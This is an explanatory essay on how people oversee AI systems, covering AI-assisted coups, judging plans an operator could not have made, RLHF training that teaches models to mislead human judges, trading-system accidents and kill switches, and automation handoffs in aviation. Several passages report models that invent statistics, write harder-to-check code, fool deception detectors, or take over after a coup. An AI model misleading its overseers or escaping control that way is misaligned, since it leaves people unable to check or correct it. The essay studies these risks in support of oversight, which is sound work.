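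AI systems could also refuse orders. Developers could train a model to reject orders that break the constitution, and every copy would then reject them, which might be more reliable than depending on the courage of individual officers. This protection would depend on whoever controls the training, and secret loyalties are dangerous because they corrupt that training. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend auditing models for such loyalties and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

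Opponents of a coup would also have AI. If several groups have systems of similar ability, a plotter's agents would face other agents trying to detect and stop them. This is a good reason to doubt that a small lead would be enough to take over a country. The argument is weaker if one organization is far ahead or if the plotter already commands the government's systems.

A plotter who replaces soldiers with AI would also be taking a risk, because few people would be left to keep the AI under control and the plotter would have to trust it with the power to overthrow a state. If the AI has aims of its own, it could end up in charge after a coup that a person started.

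## Whether people can judge a plan they could not have made

A well-meaning operator can still do a great deal of harm by approving a bad plan. Rejecting every plan would stop all the bad ones but make the system useless, so the operator has to tell good plans from bad ones, including plans they could not have thought of themselves.

Sometimes this is easy. The Jacobian conjecture, which took its current form in 1939, concerns polynomial rules that move every point in space to another point. It held that if such a rule stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, it never moves two points to the same place. In July 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Fable disproved it. The counterexample fitted into one social media post, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reprinted. The rule moves the point (x, y, z) to the point with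 these coordinates:

```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Anyone can check that the inputs (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) both give (0, 2, 0), but checking that the stretching factor is constant takes some university calculus.

Earlier attempts to prove the Jacobian conjecture were much harder to check than a single counterexample, because a long proof can fail at any line. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that the famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner each claimed a proof, and that both proofs contained subtle errors.

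The difficulty of finding an answer doesn't determine the difficulty of checking it. A machine can check some answers, and an expert can check others given enough time. For the rest, nobody can be sure whether the answer was right until someone acts on it and sees what happens.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Airlines and factories use linear programming to find the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements. The requirements define a many-sided solid called a polytope, and the simplex method, a standard way of solving such problems, moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the shortest path between any two corners never has more than n − d edges, where n is the number of flat faces and d is the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so the limit is three, which is the number of edges between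 opposite corners. Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only about 5%.

Mathematicians then asked whether the number of steps always stays below some polynomial in n and d. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running a public online project in 2010 to try to settle this "polynomial Hirsch conjecture". On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof by an internal model, which Faisal (2026) described in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. The disproof constructs polytopes on which the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial.

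In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without having looked at it, because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs. Nobody could confirm the disproof by measuring one of the counterexamples. An AI model told Huiberts that the smallest has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits. Experts' intuitions weren't much help either, since some had expected the conjecture to be true and others false.

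Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Each step has to follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps, and a small core program tests this mechanically, whatever the author's motives. A model with hostile aims could write a persuasive argument for a false theorem, but it would have to find a flaw in Lean itself for Lean to accept it. Scientific American wrote of another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct.

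People still have to read what Lean has checked. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October, describes a counterexample to a conjecture in algebra. The same construction would also produce a non-sofic group, but the statement that Lean checked leaves this out. A reader who saw only that the paper had a Lean proof could easily believe that Lean had checked this claim too. Other results in the collection had no Lean version, and OpenAI warned in its notes, which Fortnow (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Math Collection*, that some of those "could have issues".

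Lean also can't check whether a theorem matters. For the Hirsch result, that took someone who knew simplex software. According to Huiberts, the result has little practical relevance because real simplex software doesn't move from one exact corner to the next. It often shifts the requirements slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a version of the method that does this is fast.

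Most plans about people, markets or policy depend on questions of this sort. Suppose an AI system advises a supermarket to raise the price of milk by 5%. A machine can check that revenue will rise if sales fall by less than about 4.8%, but it can't check whether the fall will be that small, because that depends on what customers can afford and what rival shops do next. A formal proof would have to assume how much sales will fall, which is the doubtful part. With a school reform, even the goal is hard to state, since parents and teachers disagree about what a good result would be.

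Developers can sometimes make an AI's work easier to judge by giving the task a score. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can delegate research tasks that have a score anyone can verify, even to AI systems they don't trust. But people would still have to choose which scores are worth raising, and some questions are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

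### What experts can check, given time

Mathematicians were able to judge a proof that their field had failed to find for 80 years. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine of them verified and shortened it, then wrote a companion paper.

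This is probably the best case for the human operator, but it took nine specialists. An operator who could check any one answer may still be unable to check them all. By 7 October, Fortnow's selection from OpenAI's later release contained 188 papers, and reviewing each one the same way would take 1,692 expert reviews. In November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs.

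In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied AI safety research, where experts agree much less on what makes a good proposal than mathematicians do on what makes a proof. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

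Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, Baig and colleagues found 68% agreement with the judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident. Some disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

The final test used 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers would prefer the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were close to chance.

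The 77% figure comes from pairs chosen because one proposal looked clearly better, so it would be lower for ordinary choices. It also measures agreement with a colleague, not whether the research would have succeeded. Still, experienced people judging an AI's plans in their own field could barely agree on which plans were good when they first read them.

Models do much better when an experiment produces a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and compared how efficiently they chose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power of the best human attempt to reach the same score, though this estimate is very uncertain. For now, an experienced researcher probably adds more by choosing the project than by reviewing each experiment.

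### What a person adds to a better adviser

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve the result when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen it when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, which are the kind an operator performs. The experiments predate the current generation of AI, so they are a poor guide to how often AI outperforms people today.

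A human operator can make an AI system's answers less accurate. Suppose the system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its operator, who can't tell which answers are wrong, reverses one in ten at random. The final answers will be right only 82% of the time.

An operator and an AI together can be less accurate than the AI alone and still be safer, because an operator who refuses a plan usually leaves things as they were rather than doing the opposite of what the AI advised. If the operator refuses one plan in ten at random, this prevents a tenth of the disasters and a tenth of the improvements. That may be worthwhile if the disasters are bad enough, but a random number generator could do the same, so a human operator is useful only if they are more likely to refuse a bad plan than a good one.

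An AI's test scores alone are not enough to predict how well a person and the AI will perform together. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that this also applies to misuse, and that safety tests should measure how much a system increases its user's ability to cause harm.

### When only the outcome can tell

People who can't judge an adviser's reasoning can still judge its record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard, and an earlier group of students had got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of them with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each. Over the first four conversations, the adviser argued for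 the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation measured how far the participant had come to rely on the adviser.

When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, they followed the reliable AI adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Conversation alone didn't help them tell the two apart. Without the correct answers, the reliable adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Participants tended to trust the AI from the start and lost that trust only when they saw it make mistakes.

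Participants had to answer quick puzzles without looking anything up, whereas a doctor or an engineer can usually consult a colleague. In another way the experiment was too easy, because real advisers are seldom wrong every time. An adviser that is right about small matters and wrong about a large one is much harder to catch. In the first experiment, some participants had an adviser that was right four times and then argued for a wrong answer. In that last conversation, it was about as persuasive as it was for participants overall.

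The record also builds up slowly for the plans that matter most, and no one can build one up for plans that might cause human extinction. Suppose one adviser on economic policy is right 90% of the time and another is right 60% of the time. Five successes in a row are about 7.6 times as likely with the better adviser, so they would be fairly good evidence that an adviser is the better one. But if each policy takes four years to show its effects, and governments try them one after another, collecting that evidence takes 20 years. The developer will have replaced the AI system many times by then.

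### When training rewards approval

A plan is harder for the operator to judge if training has selected for convincing answers. In 2012, when this was a thought experiment, Yudkowsky warned about explanations chosen for their effect. Developers now train chatbots on human ratings, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot is rewarded for answers with high predicted ratings. If raters miss an error, the chatbot gets the same reward as it would for a correct answer.

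Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, first demonstrated the effect with ordinary training and human judges. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They used two rewards for the question answering, one based on ratings from the same kind of task and the other on general ratings of chatbots. They had too few human ratings for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose simple tests because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write simple tests themselves.

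They then asked 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience to judge the outputs, and paid them more for correct judgments. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted as correct:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions, ratings from the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Text questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
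| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. After the models were trained on general chatbot ratings, judges caught about 30% of their mistakes, down from about 53%. The share that judges missed therefore rose from about 47% to 70%, so the same number of mistakes with the same average loss would cause about one and a half times as much expected harm.

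The judges spent slightly longer on programs written after the training and ran slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy. But the models had learned to make errors that were harder to find. They invented statistics to support wrong answers, and their arguments stopped contradicting themselves. Their programs became harder to read, which left the judges relying on tests. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. The program from before the training passed 58% of them, yet its mistake was easier to spot.

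No one had asked the models to mislead anybody. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified the bad programs written by a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but on these models it did little better than guessing. The models only had to give answers, so a tool trained this way could become harder to supervise even if it gained no new ways to act.

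The experiment probably exaggerates how helpless a careful operator would be. Judges had ten minutes for each program and three minutes for each text question, though many of the texts would take 15 minutes to read. The models were also tiny by today's standards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. But developers can do this only if they can tell which answers are correct, so they are least able to do it for the plans that people find hardest to judge.

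*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found similar effects elsewhere. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test about marketplace products, it also made several kinds of misleading language more common, including "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the only reward was for changing a listener's belief. With stubborn listeners, one model went from about one invented claim per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. The listeners were simulated, so this is better evidence of what the training encourages than of what people would believe. Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't remove the problem. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026),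 when an AI judge has no correct answer to compare with, a model trained against it can also learn to make wrong answers more convincing.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers often skimmed for keywords, tended to fill in the gaps in fluent answers, and had trouble spotting logical contradictions. An operator who repairs a bad argument without noticing will think the argument was good.

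### Helping people to judge

One reply is that operators don't have to judge alone. Another AI system could criticize the plan, or two systems could argue for opposite answers while the operator decides between them. The operator could also break a question into smaller ones. Proponents of these methods hope that a person who can't assess a whole argument can assess the particular point it depends on.

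Debate has some support from experiments with people. Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models argue about a text that the judges couldn't read (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate. The models could support their arguments with quotations that software had checked against the text. A debate about next year's house prices would have no text to check quotations against.

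More recently, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the errors weaker AI models make when judging stronger ones. In 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats, at least 70% of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong answers. Judges given only one side's arguments tended to accept any plausible story. Judges given no arguments tried to work out the answer themselves, and sometimes rejected a correct answer because their own reasoning was wrong.

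Debate therefore depends on critics finding more of the real flaws without inventing any, and on judges checking the objections instead of simply believing them. Invented flaws can outnumber real ones when most answers are correct. Suppose 5% of an AI system's answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of those but also to 20% of the correct ones. In 1,000 answers, it will raise 40 justified objections and 190 mistaken ones. The operator will learn to expect objections to be mistaken and may start accepting answers without checking them, much as people tire of approving one action after another.

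A simpler precaution is to decide on an answer before reading the AI's explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested this on ten AI judges that had proved easy to mislead with plausible explanations. Answering the question first made them reject 13% more wrong answers, and telling them to be conservative made them reject 25% more, though the results varied between judges. The larger difficulty for people is that they can't answer first unless they know how to answer the question. Answering first would help a doctor reviewing a routine diagnosis much more than one reviewing a treatment that no doctor would have thought of.

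Breaking the question into parts avoids some of this difficulty. A hospital manager might be unable to judge a new staffing plan as a whole, but could check whether every ward has a nurse each night and whether anyone works two shifts in a row. However, a plan can be bad even if each part passes its check. Two drugs may each be safe at the prescribed dose but dangerous together, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time will approve both. Someone has to think to check the combination, which can require as much understanding as making the plan. Wen and colleagues also point out that most research on assisted judging hasn't tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors, where operators need the help most.

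When argument can't settle whether a plan is good, operators can often test it on a small scale. A government could try an AI's housing policy in one town before adopting it nationally, and a company could offer a new price to 1% of its customers. The operator then needs to judge only whether the trial is safe, which is usually much easier than judging the plan. But some plans behave differently at full scale. If one town pays its residents' rent, people may move there from the next town, while a national scheme may push up rents. A few actions, such as releasing an engineered virus, can't be tried on a small scale at all.

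## When machines act faster than people: evidence from algorithmic trading

Even an operator with perfect judgment needs time to read each proposal. At 30 seconds per review, the operator can complete 960 reviews in an eight-hour day. A system that proposes ten actions a second produces 288,000 proposals in that time, so the operator sees one in 300. If the operator chooses which proposals to review at random, they will catch at most one in 300 of the bad ones on average.

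The length of the working day makes no difference. If r is the number of actions per second and t is the number of seconds per review, one person can review this share, up to a maximum of 100%:

Share reviewed = 1 / (r × t)

| Time per review | One action a minute | One action a second | Ten actions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 0.83% | 0.083% |

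If a system takes ten actions a second and each takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing them all would take 300 people. A smaller team could review a larger share by reading faster, but reviewers who spend five seconds on each action will miss more.

A company can get around this by having software pick out the actions that look most dangerous, or by having a person approve a large batch of actions at once. The first method is safe only if the software picks the right actions. Trading firms use both methods, and for years their programs have placed orders much faster than people can read them. The programs in the three accidents below followed fixed rules and had no aims of their own, so the accidents are evidence about mistakes rather than misalignment.

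### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the system's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, according to the order that settled the case, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US stock markets.)

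The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when an order was complete, but Knight moved that counter in 2005 and never retested Power Peg. The new code reused the signal that had switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that signal on 1 August, the eighth server continuously sent small orders for each of them.

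Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened. At 8:01 that morning, an internal system began emailing a group of employees about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled", which referred to a function that should have been out of use for nine years. The system had sent 97 of these emails by 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

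After the market opened, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. A person reviewing one trade every 30 seconds would have checked 90 in that time. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

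Senior staff noticed large positions building up at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the orders continued. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those as well. Disconnecting SMARS at 9:31 would have stopped the orders even if nobody understood the cause.

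### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US markets were already nervous about economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth more than $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such contracts.

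The CFTC and the SEC investigated together. According to the summary of their report in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's trader could have managed the sale personally or sold the contracts in one block, but used a program instead. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

This rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. But fast trading programs at other firms had begun passing contracts back and forth, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. That raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. At 50,000 contracts a minute, the selling program would sell 4,500, just as such buyers were becoming scarce.

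The firm sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Over the same period, sellers trading for longer-term reasons sold about 80,000 contracts in total, while buyers of that kind bought only about 50,000. The price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of just 1,100 contracts, as Duffy (2010) told the Senate on behalf of CME Group, which runs the E-Mini market.

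At 2:45:28, CME's software automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers came in, and prices began to recover. The firm's program kept selling until 2:51, even as prices rose. The Dow Jones index of US shares had fallen nearly 1,000 points but finished the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

No person could have stepped in during that last half-second. But someone at the firm could have switched the program off in the 13 minutes before then, and the trader could have set a minimum price before starting the program.

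The five-second pause was also too short for a person to review much, but long enough for programs, and traders who already wanted to buy, to place new orders. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, and CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard. Still, E-Minis recovered before a large fund that follows the same index, as we would expect if the pause helped. The pause couldn't halt trading elsewhere, though, and a second crisis hit individual shares at about the same time. CME Group (2010) called for similar pauses in every market.

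### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

At Knight, people were watching a program that had gone wrong. At Citigroup, the program did what a person told it to do.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. A program for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly in the order system, which had one box for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. The FCA and another British regulator later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

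The trader did check the figure, but in a field that relied on a price feed that was down. The system therefore assumed a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected this figure apart from the minus sign, which a sale would explain. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the "soft" warnings, which traders are allowed to dismiss. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) says they were easy to click through. "Hard" blocks, which no trader can override, removed $248 billion of the order. The trader then clicked OK on a last box that gave the remaining total as about $196 billion, nearly 3,400 times the intended sale.

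Most of the order then went to a program that spreads sales over the rest of the day. Automatic limits there suspended orders worth another $163 billion. Even so, within five minutes an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close.

Two teams should have noticed the very large orders. The first was on leave, and its replacements took no action on 284 alerts about them. When the market fell, the replacements phoned other desks and searched the news for the cause. The second team's software had filtered out all but eight of those alerts, and the team didn't send its warning email until 9:31.

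The trader found the mistake first. At 9:07 the trader opened a separate risk screen, expecting a positive balance of about $1.1 billion, but saw a negative balance of $800 million that was growing fast. After several attempts, they cancelled the order at 9:10:30. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

Automatic limits stopped or suspended about 93% of the mistaken order by value, while the approval steps that relied on the trader's attention stopped none of it. But the limits still let through an order hundreds of times too large, and a person had to recognize that the whole sale was a mistake. As in the false missile alarm of 1980, a second source of information helped people recognize the error.

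### What slower machines would have prevented

Knight's system resembled an autonomous agent with people watching it, though it had no goals. Citigroup's was closer to a powerful tool with an operator or, more precisely, an approval-gated system, since it acted once the trader clicked OK. In the flash crash, a person launched a program that worked as instructed, and much of the damage came from how other programs reacted to it.

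Knight would have gained most from a slower system. It lost about $115 per trade on average. If SMARS had made one trade a second, it would have made 2,700 in 45 minutes and, at the same average loss, lost about $310,000 instead of $460 million. The faulty code would still have run, but staff would have had time to make a few wrong guesses about the problem before the losses became large.

A slower sale would probably have softened the flash crash too. The firm sold nearly 4,000 contracts a minute, but would have averaged about 190 if it had spread the sale over six and a half hours. Slowing one seller wouldn't have slowed the others, though, and Chilton said there was no single culprit. Markets can also crash when people place the orders, as they did in 1929.

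A delay before the first sale might not have helped at Citigroup, because the trader had already looked at the order and was satisfied with it. The trader noticed the mistake only because the sales appeared on another screen. But selling slowly helped a great deal. In nearly 14 minutes the program sold less than 1% of the $189 billion that had reached it, so the trader still had time to cancel the rest.

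A person using a powerful system can make a bigger mistake in one click than a faulty program makes in 45 minutes. The Citigroup trader's slip created an order more than 60 times as large as all the positions Knight's program built up by accident. Citigroup's smaller loss therefore doesn't show that its arrangement was ten times safer than Knight's.

### Limits that people set and machines enforce

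No one can approve trades at this speed, so people set the limits beforehand and machines apply them. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It requires brokers to have automatic checks that refuse an order if its price or size looks like a mistake, if it seems to duplicate another, or if it would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

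The rule already applied to Knight in 2012, but Knight hadn't connected its limits to the system that sent the orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic cut-off at the account's $2 million limit would have acted in about a second. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

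An automatic cut-off like this is a kind of kill switch. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists among its lessons for other brokers controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. A kill switch stops one firm's system, whereas a trading halt like CME's stops everyone in that market from trading.

Checks before an order goes out can prevent the loss altogether. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked oversized baskets since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the whole $444 billion order. Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the accident.

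Whether this counts as human control depends on what a person has to decide. Someone at Citigroup had time to think about the New York limit before choosing it, and regulators can ask that person to justify the choice. But nobody judges each trade as it happens. People control which trades are possible, and the program or the trader chooses among them. For preventing oversized orders, a limit works better than asking a person to approve each one, because people get tired and may assume that a familiar-looking number is right.

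A limit also applies whether a person or a program makes the mistake. With a $4 billion block, the largest order that a trader can send by mistake is the same as the largest that a faulty program can send. In this narrow sense, limits can make a tool with an operator and an autonomous agent equally risky. Their expected harm may still differ, because an agent can send many more orders just below the limit, unless another limit covers the total.

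People still have to keep the limits up to date. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup loosened a control that suspended trading in a share, raising the threshold from a 5% price move to 15%. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the 2022 accident.

A limit can also leave a job half done. In 2018, a Citigroup client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than €20 million. Citigroup staff split the buy order into smaller parts and resubmitted one of them in time, but they didn't notice that the exchange had also rejected the sell order. Buying 2 million shares without the matching sale pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

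The method suits trading because software can measure an order in shares and dollars before sending it. Nobody knows how to write a similar limit on how misleading a letter may be, or on how much an answer would help someone make a poison. Trading can also stop for a few seconds with little harm, because everyone still owns what they owned before, while an aircraft can't stop in midair. And a firm can reverse a mistaken purchase by selling the shares, usually at a loss, but pausing after a virus has been released wouldn't bring it back.

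### AI traders

AI agents may make a flash crash harder to foresee. An engineer could read a rule such as "sell 9% of the previous minute's volume" and work out how it might go wrong, but a neural network has no such rule to read. If agents at different firms react to the same news in the same way, they could also turn a small fall in prices into a large one.

The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI in financial markets within about a year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no risk from it to the whole financial system at the time, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes the risks as likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". By November, Hall was warning that autonomous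 trading agents might collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to find someone to trade with, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

Few financial firms so far give AI agents broad autonomy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarizes a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover financial services generally, so they don't show how much agents trade. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that professional traders think agents are a long way from replacing them,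 partly because an agent might go rogue and partly because clients value human relationships. The traders may be right, but the risk to their own jobs could bias their judgment.

In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said it was unlikely to be realistic to have a person in the loop for every action an agent takes (Breeden, 2026). She suggested that markets might need circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into the agents' goals. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on Project Logos, which has AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, when many traders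 buy or sell the same things at once.

Firms' own limits can't easily prevent herding, because it can do damage without any agent exceeding them. Suppose 100 firms each allow their agents to sell up to $1 billion of shares in an hour. If bad news leads each firm's agents to sell $900 million at once, the market has to absorb $90 billion of sales, even though every firm stayed within its limit. An exchange can halt trading when prices fall too far, but someone has to set the threshold beforehand. If it is too low, the halt will keep investors from selling when the news really is bad, and if it is too high, most of the damage will happen before the halt.

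## Taking back control: evidence from pilots and drivers

Pilots can't stop an airliner in midair to find out what went wrong, the way an exchange can stop trading. If the autopilot switches off, a pilot must take over at once, and a driver must do the same when a car stops steering itself at highway speed. These handoffs tend to come at bad moments, because automatic systems usually switch off in conditions they can't handle.

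### What automation leaves to the person

Designers often automate a job because they think people do it unreliably. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that they still leave the human operator whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate. When a computer runs a chemical plant under normal conditions, the operator's job is to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. The operator no longer does the routine work that gave them practice for handling those faults.

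Some of the difficulty comes from limited attention. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens, so a plant needs automatic alarms. But then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. One traditional remedy is to make operators log the readings, though Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

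Even an alert operator may not know the state of the plant. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds can't do this. Automation can also compensate for a developing fault, so the operator sees nothing unusual until it is too late.

Operators also lose skill without practice. A practiced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice tends to overcorrect and then can't tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from the corrections. Bainbridge also worried about later generations of operators, who would supervise automated plants without the years of manual experience that the first supervisors had.

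These problems need different remedies. An alarm can bring back an operator's attention in a second, but the operator may still not know what has happened. A clear display may show them, but it won't help if they have forgotten what to do. Skill requires practice beforehand, either in a simulator or by running the plant by hand for part of each shift. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response for failures that are too fast for anyone to handle. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

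### Air France flight 447

On 31 May 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. It crashed at sea, and the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the end of the flight from recorders recovered from the seabed 23 months later.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, and the less experienced of the two remaining copilots was flying. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes used to measure airspeed. The computers received inconsistent speeds, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

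| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up; a stall warning sounds briefly twice |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed display on the left is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins; the pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up |
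| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The ice disturbed the speed displays for at most about a minute. By then the aircraft had climbed towards 38,000 feet, lost speed and begun to stall. The other pilot had noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, but the pilot flying lowered the nose too little. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose firmly, but the crew never recognized that the aircraft had stalled.

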